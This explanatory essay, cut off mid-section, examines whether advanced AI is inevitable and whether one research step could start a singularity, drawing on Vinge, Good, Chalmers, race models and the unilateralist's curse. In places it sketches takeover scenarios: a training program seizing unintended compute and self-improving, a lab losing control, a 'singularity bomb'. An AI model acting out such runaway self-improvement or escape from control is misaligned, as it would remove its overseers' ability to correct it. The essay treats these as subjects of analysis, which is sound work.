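# Whether advanced AI is inevitable, and whether one research mistake could start a singularity

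## What the two claims say and where they come from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical transition in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, progress outruns human understanding, and life no longer resembles what it was before. Two claims about it have circulated together for more than thirty years. The first is that people cannot avoid advanced AI, because anyone who declines to build it only gives a rival the advantage. The second is that a few researchers could start the transition with a small step, without realizing what it would lead to. Both claims appear in Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a symposium on the future that NASA co-sponsored. Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction.

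### AGI, superintelligence and Good's argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence means a system far more capable than the best people in nearly every intellectual field. Where to draw these lines is a matter of taste. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) define AGI as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and add that the first such system will already beat people at many of them. They call a system superintelligent only if it outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The 2010 limit stops the experts from building a superintelligence and using it to solve the problem. AlphaGo does not count as a superintelligence because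 its superhuman ability is limited to go.

The idea that AGI would lead quickly to superintelligence comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began by asserting that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and thought it more likely than not that the first ultraintelligent machine would be built before the end of the twentieth century.

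Good also replied to the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good argued that if anyone could build such a machine, twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat complains with some justice that people who quote Good tend to drop his final proviso, that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity needs to make only if it were docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

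The philosopher David Chalmers later laid the argument out so that a critic could see which piece to attack. In the version of Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, it has three premises:

1. There will be AI of at least human level, before long.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is, superintelligence will soon follow.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon" means within decades. The third premise expresses Good's idea, and it depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence must bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before. After 49 generations, the latest is a hundred times as intelligent as the first. Now suppose the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on. Intelligence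 then levels off about 21 percent above its starting point, so there is no intelligence explosion. Formal models of self-improvement are largely attempts to find out which pattern is closer to the truth.

All three premises include the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage, or a decision by people not to go ahead. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were unwillingness and active prevention. Good's argument therefore describes what would happen if nobody stopped the process, and it would take a separate argument to show whether anybody could.

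John von Neumann used the word "singularity" in conversation, as Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958, for a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Vinge put it into print in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, comparing the change to the center of a black hole. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the passage in its *Singularity* entry. Chalmers distinguishes three senses of the word. In the loose sense, technology changes ever faster and the consequences become unpredictable. In the moderate sense, which he treats as the core one, Good's intelligence explosion occurs. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity in a finite time.

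The strict sense comes from simple arithmetic. Suppose designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds four, so infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. Physics rules this out, and Genewein and colleagues note that in finite natural systems friction usually bends such a curve into an S-shape long before that point. Here "singularity" means the rapid transition that would follow an intelligence explosion, after which earlier models of human affairs no longer apply, which is roughly what Vinge meant.

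### What Vinge wrote in 1993

Vinge began by predicting that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways it might happen: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, computer interfaces so close that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depended on better hardware, and he based his dates mainly on how steadily hardware had been improving.

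Vinge made the inevitability claim in a section on whether the singularity can be avoided. He first conceded that it might not happen at all. John Searle and Roger Penrose had argued against thinking machines, and if single neurons compute more than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. In that case, Vinge thought, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, and the runaway would never come. He then wrote, "But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it.

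His reason was competition. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so forbidding such advances by law or custom "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He applied the same reasoning to safety rules. Rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it weaker than an unrestricted one, and competition among people would favor the dangerous model. This is a good argument against a ban by one country. It is much less complete for the case he named, in which all governments are afraid, because they would then have a motive to enforce a common ban on each other, and he offered little reason to expect that ban to fail except how large the advantage from breaking it would be.

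The claim about a trigger takes up a few lines in an earlier passage about what the arrival would look like. Vinge expected the arrival to be faster than any previous technical revolution because it involves an intellectual runaway. The event that set it off would probably be unexpected, "perhaps even to the researchers involved", and he imagined them protesting afterwards that all their earlier models had been catatonic and "We were just tweaking some parameters". He gave no argument that the decisive step must be small. Fifteen years later, in an essay for *IEEE Spectrum* that Gizmodo excerpted, he described a group doing intentional research and exploring the parameters of its general theory. One experiment finally succeeds, and the world changes within hours. In this version the researchers make no mistake, but their success is far larger than they had imagined.

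After calling the singularity an inevitable consequence of human competitiveness and of what technology makes possible, Vinge added, "And yet ... we are the initiators". Small things set off even the largest avalanche, he wrote, so people have some freedom to choose the initial conditions and make the outcome less hostile, though the right nudge may be hard to identify. He used avalanches and earthquakes to illustrate the lack of clear warning only later, in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005), when he discussed a "hard takeoff" (a transition lasting perhaps less than 100 hours). Still, the avalanche image shows how one person can hold both claims, since a slope loaded with snow will slide sooner or later, but a skier may determine when.

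Vinge's later statements were more guarded than his 1993 essay. In a 2005 talk he said the singularity was "not at all a sure thing", only the most likely future without a catastrophe, though he still saw very good arguments that banning forms of research was futile. Vinge (2007), *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described at length a world in which nobody ever learns to write software that exploits the hardware, and old nerds in 2040 ask where the singularity is. Vinge (2010) nevertheless kept the 2005–2030 window. In a remark that Elon University reproduces, he called his vision "very narrow" and said that if people ever make machines as smart as themselves, smarter ones will follow soon. All of this depends on whether such machines are technically possible.

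Good, by contrast, became more pessimistic. In a biographical note for an award in 1998, he wrote that "survival" in his old opening sentence should probably read "extinction". He thought international competition meant that people could not prevent the machines from taking over. Writing about himself in the third person, he added, "He thinks we are lemmings". Barrat found the note among papers that Good's assistant had kept.

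### Four versions of the inevitability claim

The claim that advanced AI is inevitable can rest on different views of how technology develops. Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own logic, or responds to pressures so strong that human choices hardly alter its course. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) separates a strong form, in which technology develops by internal rules and dictates social change, from a weaker one, in which technology and society influence each other but technical momentum has the greater effect. He contrasts both with the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention as an open door that people can decide whether to walk through. Writers on AI do not always keep to one view. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) notes that Mustafa Suleyman, whose book *The Coming Wave* appeared in 2023, sometimes treats exponential growth as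 built into technology and sometimes as the result of outside causes.

What matters more for testing the claim is what exactly is supposed to be inevitable, and there are at least four answers.

The weakest version is that someone will eventually build advanced AI, even if it takes two hundred years. The relevant evidence is about whether machine intelligence is physically possible, and whether important inventions normally come from several independent people, so that losing any one inventor makes little difference. Chalmers argues that it is possible because people could in principle simulate the brain closely, and because blind evolution has already produced human intelligence once. Hardly anything that happens within one lifetime could refute this version, so it is easy to defend but not much use to a government that has to make a decision this year.

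The version that says someone will build advanced AI soon needs a date, which makes it possible to prove wrong. Good's date has passed, and Vinge's is four years away. Someone can believe that advanced AI will come but deny that it will come soon. In 2010 Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 above one half, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Measurements of progress, such as trends in compute (the calculation that trains and runs AI systems) and in the efficiency of algorithms, are direct evidence about this version. Past delays to other technologies are also evidence. If people held a technology back for thirty years and then built it, that is a counterexample to "soon" but is compatible with "at some time".

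The next version of the claim is that advanced AI will take one particular form whatever people choose. Vinge clearly did not believe this, since he described four possible routes and thought people were free to set the initial conditions. The idea is now mostly implied rather than stated. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of essays by AI company leaders, finds that the essays portray AGI as something humanity will naturally reach, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, links it to a destination of democracy and the rule of law. One could test the idea by comparing independent inventions of the same thing to see how alike they were. Two groups that each built a working machine may still have built different ones, with different owners and different rules for their use.

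The final version of the claim is that no feasible policy could prevent advanced AI, which Vinge asserted about frightened governments. This differs from predicting that governments will not try. When Chalmers discussed the singularity with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not try to prevent it, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. That is a forecast about motives, and a policy could be feasible even if no government ever used it. The relevant evidence is the record of technologies that people gave up or postponed despite an incentive to pursue them, formal models of when rivals can keep an agreement, and the results of attempts to slow AI. A case of lasting restraint would count against this version, more heavily if the forbidden technology had offered a large advantage. Failed attempts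 support it only to the extent that they resemble the best attempt anyone could make.

### Three versions of the trigger claim

A trigger is the event that would start an intelligence explosion. In Vinge's essay, researchers tweaking parameters discover one by accident, when an experiment does what they hoped but to a far greater degree. Whether this is plausible depends on how AI has improved so far. If it has improved through thousands of small changes, a single change that starts an intelligence explosion would be a break with the past. Discontinuities, meaning jumps in a measured trend equal to many years of earlier progress, would make such a trigger easier to believe. Trend data alone cannot settle the question, because a trend can be smooth right up to a threshold.

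In an error with runaway effects, unlike an accidental discovery, the system does something its makers would have prevented if they had known. For example, a training program might gain access to far more computing power than anyone intended and go on improving itself over a weekend. Vinge based his belief in a sudden takeoff partly on fast malicious software, and in the passage Gizmodo reprinted he mentioned the Slammer worm, which spread across the internet within minutes in 2003. The relevant evidence is the record of how often laboratory mistakes happen, in AI and in other fields, how far their effects spread, and what stopped them. Careful procedure can reduce such errors, but it may not make accidental discoveries any less likely.

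In the last version, one actor takes the step deliberately, perhaps at the climax of a military arms race, which was on Vinge's 2005 list of ways a hard takeoff might begin. The list also includes an innocent experiment and a "perhaps inadvertent" marketing coup. Chalmers considers a single smarter-than-human system that greatly values creating still smarter ones. An explosion may well be inevitable if this system is the first of its kind, but if others already exist, they may be able to block it. His worst case is a "singularity bomb", a system that someone designs mainly to destroy the planet and, until it can, to build more intelligent systems with the same aim. The relevant evidence concerns how many actors could take the step alone, what it would cost them, and whether the rest could stop them in time.

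Genewein and colleagues suggest that a series of transformative changes across science and technology could describe the future better than one large step when AGI arrives. There may then be no single trigger, so the trigger claim could be false even if the inevitability claim is true.

### Where the claims conflict

A hypothetical example shows how the two claims conflict. If ten research groups each have an independent 2 percent chance per year of finding the decisive step, the probability that at least one finds it within twenty years is 98 percent. With nine groups, it is 97 percent. In this example, one researcher's mistake or lucky experiment can determine when and in which laboratory the transition starts, but it has almost no influence on whether the transition starts.

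Now let the step require a freak accident, with a chance of 1 in 10,000 per group per year. The same ten groups have a 2 percent chance of reaching it in twenty years. Over a thousand years the chance rises to 63 percent, so even a very rare accident can fit the claim that advanced AI will come at some time, provided people keep experimenting for centuries. It cannot support the claim that it will come soon. Someone who says that advanced AI is certain within a decade and also that it hangs on a fluke has to give up one or the other. (Real groups read the same papers and copy each other's methods, so their chances would not be independent, but that does not rescue the combination.)

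The two claims conflict only over rare accidents. If rivalry drives AI forward, a deliberate act by one rival would just be how the inevitable event happens. On policy, the two claims strengthen each other, because a smaller decisive step is harder for inspectors to see coming and a ban on it has to cover more groups. A step that needs an enormous data center is easier to police, and a group is less likely to take it without noticing.

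The claim that AI must take one particular form has the opposite problem, because the trigger could matter a great deal even if the transition were certain. Chalmers points out that the values of early systems may constrain the values of the systems they create, which may in turn constrain their successors. If so, an accident that determines which system comes first could also determine what all the later ones are like.

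## Models of rivalry: when competition forces development and when one actor is enough

Vinge's argument that competition makes advanced AI unavoidable needs four premises:

1. Advanced AI gives its owner a large economic or military advantage.
2. Anyone who goes without it ends up worse off than before.
3. At least one actor able to build it would rather do so, whatever the others do.
4. Nobody can stop that actor, either by force or by an agreement that holds.

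If all four claims are true, someone will build advanced AI. The most doubtful claim is that some actor would build it regardless of what the others did. Game theory is useful here because anyone who draws up a payoff table has to state what each side would gain or lose.

### Why holdouts give in

The political scientist Allan Dafoe worked out a general version of the argument in a 2015 article on technological determinism. He explained it again in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, when he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. His argument starts from a disagreement among scholars. Those who study one invention closely find people arguing over designs and following dead ends, and conclude that people shape technology. Those who look across centuries find trends that nobody seems to steer, such as the rise in the speed of transport,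 and lean toward determinism. Dafoe thinks both groups have found something real, just as wind explains ripples on the sea and the Moon explains its tides.

Dafoe connects the two scales through selection. A community can live however it likes for a while, but it needs resources to keep going, and eventually it meets a neighbor with better machines or weapons. He answers Roland's image of the open door, which Jedlička endorses, by saying that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

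Dafoe's main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for more than two hundred years, gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns until, by his account, Japan had lost the technology. In 1853 Commodore Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships and demonstrated his cannons. He gave the Japanese white flags to wave when they wanted the shelling to stop, and promised to return in a year with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, Japan was determined to modernize. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that Japan could hold out so long only because it was an island.

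Dafoe's mechanism works only if the technology gives its users a real advantage and some group that adopts it can reach the groups that don't. He also concedes that military competition has weakened a lot in the modern era, although warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence governments.

Japan is good evidence that competition eventually defeats a holdout, but not that this happens soon, since Japan held out for two centuries. Japan also gave in to ships that already existed, whereas nobody yet has the machine that Vinge wrote about, so the pressure to build it must come from what people expect their rivals to do. Dafoe argues that expectations can have this effect because groups try to work out in advance what competition will do to them, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing one plane after another. That is plausible, but it makes the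 outcome depend on expectations, which can be wrong. AI also differs from steamships in that some people fear it might destroy the country that builds it, which nobody thought about steamships.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose two rivals must each decide whether to build advanced AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one builds, the builder gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both build, neither gains an edge and each gets 2. The numbers are illustrative.

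| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A does better by building (4 against 3), and if B builds, A still does better by building (2 against 1). B reasons the same way, so both build and get 2, although both would get 3 if they held back. Promising to hold back doesn't change this, because each side gains by breaking the promise. If AI developers are in this position, the competition argument holds unless somebody can enforce an agreement.

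Now add a shared danger. Suppose that building causes a catastrophe with probability p, and that the catastrophe ruins both sides and is worth 0 to each, whoever did the building. Every payoff except the one for mutual restraint then shrinks by the factor 1 − p. At a risk of 50 percent, the table becomes:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0.5, 2 |
| **A builds** | 2, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

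If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too (3 against 2). If B builds, A does better by building (1 against 0.5). Mutual restraint and a race are therefore both stable. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. The game changes from one type to the other at a risk of 25 percent, where the lone builder's payoff, 4 × (1 − p), falls to 3, the payoff from mutual restraint.

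Even when mutual restraint is stable, it isn't guaranteed, because each side has to trust the other enough. With these payoffs, A should hold back only if it thinks the chance that B will too is above (1 − p)/3p. At a catastrophe risk of 30 percent, A needs to be 78 percent sure that B will hold back. At 50 percent risk, it needs to be only 33 percent sure, and at 90 percent risk, 4 percent is enough. Just above the switching point, therefore, restraint is possible, but a single alarming rumor about the other side could end it.

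Trust becomes harder with more rivals. If an actor has nine rivals, each with an independent 95 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all nine hold back is 63 percent. If the payoffs depend only on whether anyone builds, that chance justifies holding back when the risk is 50 percent but not when it is 30 percent.

Each side acts on the risk it believes in, which may differ from the real one. Suppose A thinks the risk is 10 percent and B thinks it is 50 percent. By A's estimate, building alone is worth 3.6, so A builds whatever B does. B would have been happy to hold back, but builds too once it knows that A will. One optimistic side is therefore enough to start a race between two parties, even if the other believes the risk is high.

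Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a contest between the United States and its rivals to build superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. A government would race because it believed superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, and that other governments knew this. They argue that the same beliefs make racing dangerous, because a rival about to lose everything has a reason to attack first, and haste makes the winner more likely to lose control of its own system. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to race because the stakes are so high. It is weaker against someone who expects AI to bring large but ordinary advantages and little danger, because that person believes the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma.

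The first table assumes that the two sides choose only once, which complicates the claim that advanced AI is inevitable. If they choose repeatedly, and each permanently stops cooperating once the other cheats, restraint can survive even in a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs above, neither side gains by cheating as long as the chance of another round is at least 50 percent. This doesn't hold if the first side to cheat wins outright, because there are then no more rounds. But building advanced AI takes time, and if each side can see the other cheating early enough to respond, the build-up serves as the repeated rounds.

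The other complication is that two builders in a hurry may create more risk than one builder taking its time. If one builder brings a 10 percent risk and two bring 60 percent, then building alone is worth 3.6, holding back while the other builds is worth 0.9, and building together is worth 0.8. Each side would like to be the only builder, but would rather hold back than build alongside the other. This is the game of chicken, in which the stable outcomes have exactly one side building. Advanced AI therefore arrives without a race, and an agreement to slow down together would not be stable.

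### A race over safety

In these tables the risk is fixed, but in practice developers can choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calculates how much care competing teams would give up to finish first.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success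 is as bad as a disaster.

μ measures how much talent and resources matter compared with cutting corners. When it is large, the best team usually wins whatever the others do about safety. When it is small, a team can overtake almost anyone by taking more risk.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Consider a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

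- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. The gain is therefore εse/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The loss is ε/n.

The n teams are in equilibrium when gain and loss are equal, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives the report's formula for the safety level, s = μ/(n·e). This applies when μ is less than n·e, and otherwise the teams choose complete safety. When μ and e both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 percent chance of disaster, and five teams choose 0.2, which gives an 80 percent chance.

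A team gains the same amount from being reckless however many rivals it has, but it has less to lose when there are more of them, because a team in a field of five, for example, already expects to lose the race. Halving the enmity between teams improves safety exactly as much as halving the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust between groups and merging them into joint projects. They also suggest steering research toward methods where cutting corners adds little speed.

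Their strangest result concerns information. The table shows the chance of disaster from their formulas when enmity is at its maximum of 1.

| Teams | μ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities increases the danger in every row, and in the race between two teams with μ = 2 it creates all of the danger. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak and small ones if it is strong. With two teams and μ = 1, it sets its safety at half its capability. The more capable team always wins, and its capability averages two-thirds, so its safety averages one-third. When everyone's capability is public, the leader needs only enough speed to keep the runner-up from trying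 to catch up, and its safety level equals its lead, which also averages one-third. A close race is therefore more dangerous than one in which the leader is far enough ahead to be careful.

More teams usually mean more danger, but not always. When enmity is 0.5, μ is 4 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team seldom beats four others. When enmity and μ are both low, the risk can be lower if the teams know everyone's capability than if each knows only its own.

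Armstrong and colleagues thought that complete ignorance was close to the real situation in 2013, because organizations knew their own resources but had no idea how hard AI would be to build. Developers are less ignorant now that they can test each other's products on the day of release, though they can't test the systems their rivals keep in-house.

In the stag hunt, the two sides can escape a race by agreement only if each knows that the other is holding back. An inspector who can confirm this will usually also learn how capable the other side is, and in the race model that knowledge increases the danger if the agreement later fails. The report covers part of this problem in a footnote about how secrecy can get in the way of building trust. It would help if inspectors could confirm that a rival had not crossed some limit without revealing how close it was.

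The model is seriously limited as evidence about inevitability because no team can decline to take part. Somebody always builds AI, and the teams choose only how dangerous it will be. The model also assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough, so a team with no rivals would run no risk. This leaves out the possibility that even a careful team working alone could cause a catastrophe, the kind of danger that turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

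The model contains a prisoner's dilemma over how careful to be. With μ and e equal to 1, two racing teams each have an expected payoff of 0.25, but would each have 0.5 if both chose complete safety. For five teams, the figures are 0.04 and 0.2. Every team would gain from a binding safety rule, but without one, each has a reason to take less care than the others. Vinge made the same argument when he predicted that competition would favor the more dangerous machine. The model supports that prediction better than it supports the idea that someone has to build the machine.

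### The unilateralist's curse

In all of these models the actors want to beat one another. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that even when everyone in a group is trying to serve the common good, the group can take a harmful step too often if any member can act alone and their judgments differ.

Suppose some step would do more harm than good, and each of N actors has a probability p of wrongly concluding that it is worth taking. If they judge independently, the chance that all of them get it right is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If each has a 5 percent chance of error, that is 40 percent with ten actors and 64 percent with twenty. The risk rises even if no individual is more reckless, because the most optimistic actor determines whether the step is taken, and a larger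 group is likely to contain a more extreme optimist. Auctions have the same problem, which economists call the winner's curse, since the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

The errors need not be biased. In one of the paper's examples, a step has a true value of −1, and each actor's estimate is off by a random amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A single actor would go ahead 16 percent of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent.

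The grazier Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, is a historical case of one actor being enough. Many others could have done the same but had not. A more relevant case is the physicist Joseph Rotblat. In 1939 he noticed that splitting uranium released enough neutrons for a chain reaction, which could make a bomb possible. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, but at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British atomic project. He later left the Manhattan Project when he realized that he had overestimated the German threat. Rotblat acted alone for what he took to be the common good, but he did so because he feared a competitor.

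Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways to do this.

The first is for the actors to share their evidence and arguments before deciding. This may remove the disagreement, but it is hard when they don't know who the others are, and self-defeating when the information itself is dangerous.

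An actor can also correct its own estimate without talking to anyone. It should ask what the step is probably worth if everyone else has considered it and decided against it, since its own decision matters only in that case. The paper calculates the correction for a case in which the true values of possible steps vary about as much as the errors in estimating them. A lone actor should go ahead if its estimate is above 0. One of two actors should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and one of four only if its estimate is above 1, provided that the others follow the same rule.

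Failing that, an actor can keep its opinion but leave the decision to the group, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". The group might follow existing law or hold a vote. Even letting only the tallest member decide would remove the bias, although groups are unlikely to adopt that rule. A vote is far more effective. If ten actors each have an independent 5 percent chance of error, the chance that a majority is wrong is about 3 in a million. An actor who can't arrange a real vote can imagine one and go ahead only if it expects to win.

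Bostrom and colleagues consider the objection that a good deal of progress came from people who ignored the majority. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember. They add that the curse may have done some good in centuries when people deferred too much to authority, but that this defence is weaker now that scientists win prizes for originality. Critics on the forum LessWrong and related sites go further. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* complains that people invoke the idea mainly to stop others from acting. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* correctly points out that the curse is not a flaw in collective action as such, which agrees with Bostrom and colleagues' own calculation of the corrected thresholds.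 Real laboratories might not make the correction, especially when the first to finish expects to get rich.

For AI, the curse matters most if the decisive step is cheap. If only three organizations can afford it, N is 3, and with a 5 percent chance of error each, the chance that at least one errs is about 14 percent. If a few researchers with ordinary equipment could do it, N might be in the thousands, and at least one error would be almost certain. The risk also grows over the years, though more slowly than if each organization decided afresh every year, because an organization that has decided against something tends to stick to its decision. If all the actors rely on the same mistaken study, they will all make the same error, and a vote among them will not prevent it.

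The curse also works in reverse, when any single member of a group can block something. The paper's examples are vetoes in the United Nations Security Council and treaties that every signatory must ratify. Suppose a good treaty to hold back AI needed all of ten states, and each had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing. The treaty would fail about 40 percent of the time. Restraint by unanimous consent can therefore fail because one mistaken state blocks the treaty or because one mistaken developer later ignores it. A treaty that takes effect once most of the important states have joined avoids the first problem, provided the members can put enough pressure on the rest.

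### Keeping the option to stop

These models assume that everyone's view of the danger is fixed from the start. In reality people learn as they go, which gives them a reason to go slowly even if they expect the technology to be good. Suppose a technology has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10, and nobody can undo its release. Releasing it now is worth 2 on average. Suppose also that a year's delay shrinks either value by a tenth. If people learned during that year whether the technology was good, they would release it only if it was, so waiting would be worth 0.6 × 9, or 5.4. Even with only a 6 percent chance of learning the answer, waiting would be slightly better than releasing at once. With no chance of learning it, they would lose a tenth of the value by waiting and gain nothing.

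*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) presents a general model of how fast to scale up a technology that may prove harmful. It distinguishes learning by doing, which means scaling the technology up and observing the results, from learning by waiting, as when a side effect appears only after some years. Learning by doing risks scaling up something harmful that nobody can then reverse, while waiting delays the benefits. A firm decides how fast to go, but it may not bear all of the harm to society, or it may gain unusually much if things go well. A regulator wants to restrain the firm but doesn't know exactly what the firm wants or how much it will learn.

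Their solution is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm can scale up in each period, which the regulator resets as evidence comes in. They prove that no other policy has a better worst-case guarantee across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences their model allows. The cap keeps the firm from going too fast but lets it go slower if it wants to. Going slower never leaves society worse off in expectation than if the regulator had steered the technology itself, because the firm slows down to keep the option of stopping.

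Their other theorem is about whether the regulator would stick to the plan. Governments often announce a rule they later have good reason to drop, and firms that see this coming can exploit it. If the technology can take only a finite number of levels, then among the policies with the best guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have good reason to drop. Delay can also give people time to fix harms, and including this in the model strengthens the case for a limit.

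Slower development is not always better. A permanent ban would give up everything people can learn by doing. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because stronger systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal.

Their model has one regulator and one firm, so it addresses what a government should want but leaves out rivalry. If a competitor abroad releases the same technology during the year of waiting and it is harmful, the harm happens anyway. The option to stop then has no value, and the side that waited has lost a year. The value of waiting therefore depends on whether others also wait, as in the stag hunt. Still, if a year's wait is useful, an agreement between states doesn't have to be a permanent ban. States that cannot agree never to build something might agree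 to wait a year if each expects to learn from it, and a short delay requires less trust in a rival.

### Which game are developers in?

In the payoff tables, a race is the only stable outcome if the two sides choose once and the risk of catastrophe is below 25 percent. Above that, it is one of two stable outcomes. The threshold depends on how much the winner expects to gain. If the owners of a company valued being the sole builder at 8 instead of 4, because they would keep most of the profit, the risk would have to exceed 62.5 percent before they preferred mutual restraint. A country's citizens and the people who run its AI companies can therefore face different payoffs from the same technology, so the outcome depends on who makes the decision.

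No model can supply the real payoffs, and they are hard to infer from a race, because parties race in a prisoner's dilemma and also in a stag hunt when they don't trust each other. Seeing companies and states race is therefore weak evidence that they had no alternative. Lasting restraint would be more informative, because two sides who choose only once in a prisoner's dilemma would not show it.

The players' statements are not much help either. In both payoff tables, even a side that intends to build does better if the other holds back, scoring 4 instead of 2 in the first and 2 instead of 1 in the second. A government that has secretly decided to build therefore still has reason to announce that it would stop if its rivals did. Its willingness to admit inspectors is better evidence, because inspections burden a state that intends to cheat much more than one that intends to keep its word.

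Penalties can also change the payoffs. In the first table, a lone builder gains only 1 by breaking an agreement. A penalty of 1.5, perhaps through trade sanctions or a cut in the supply of chips, would lower the lone builder's payoff from 4 to 2.5 and turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, even with no risk of catastrophe. The payoffs therefore depend only partly on the technology, whereas in the competition argument they depend on it entirely. Governments set the penalties, and they can do so before anyone knows how large the risk is.

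## Models of self-improvement: whether one step could start a runaway

If AI systems that do AI research kept speeding up their own improvement, a small push would be enough to start the process, so a step that took few resources could be decisive. The unilateralist's curse is worst for such steps. People have debated whether such a runaway could happen since 2008, at first mostly with verbal arguments and more recently with growth models from economics.

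### The brain in a basement

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question in a series of blog posts, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" means that an AI very quickly improves itself. Yudkowsky thought a small team with very little hardware might take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent within months, weeks or even days. Like Good, he argued that each improved AI would be better able to find the next improvement.

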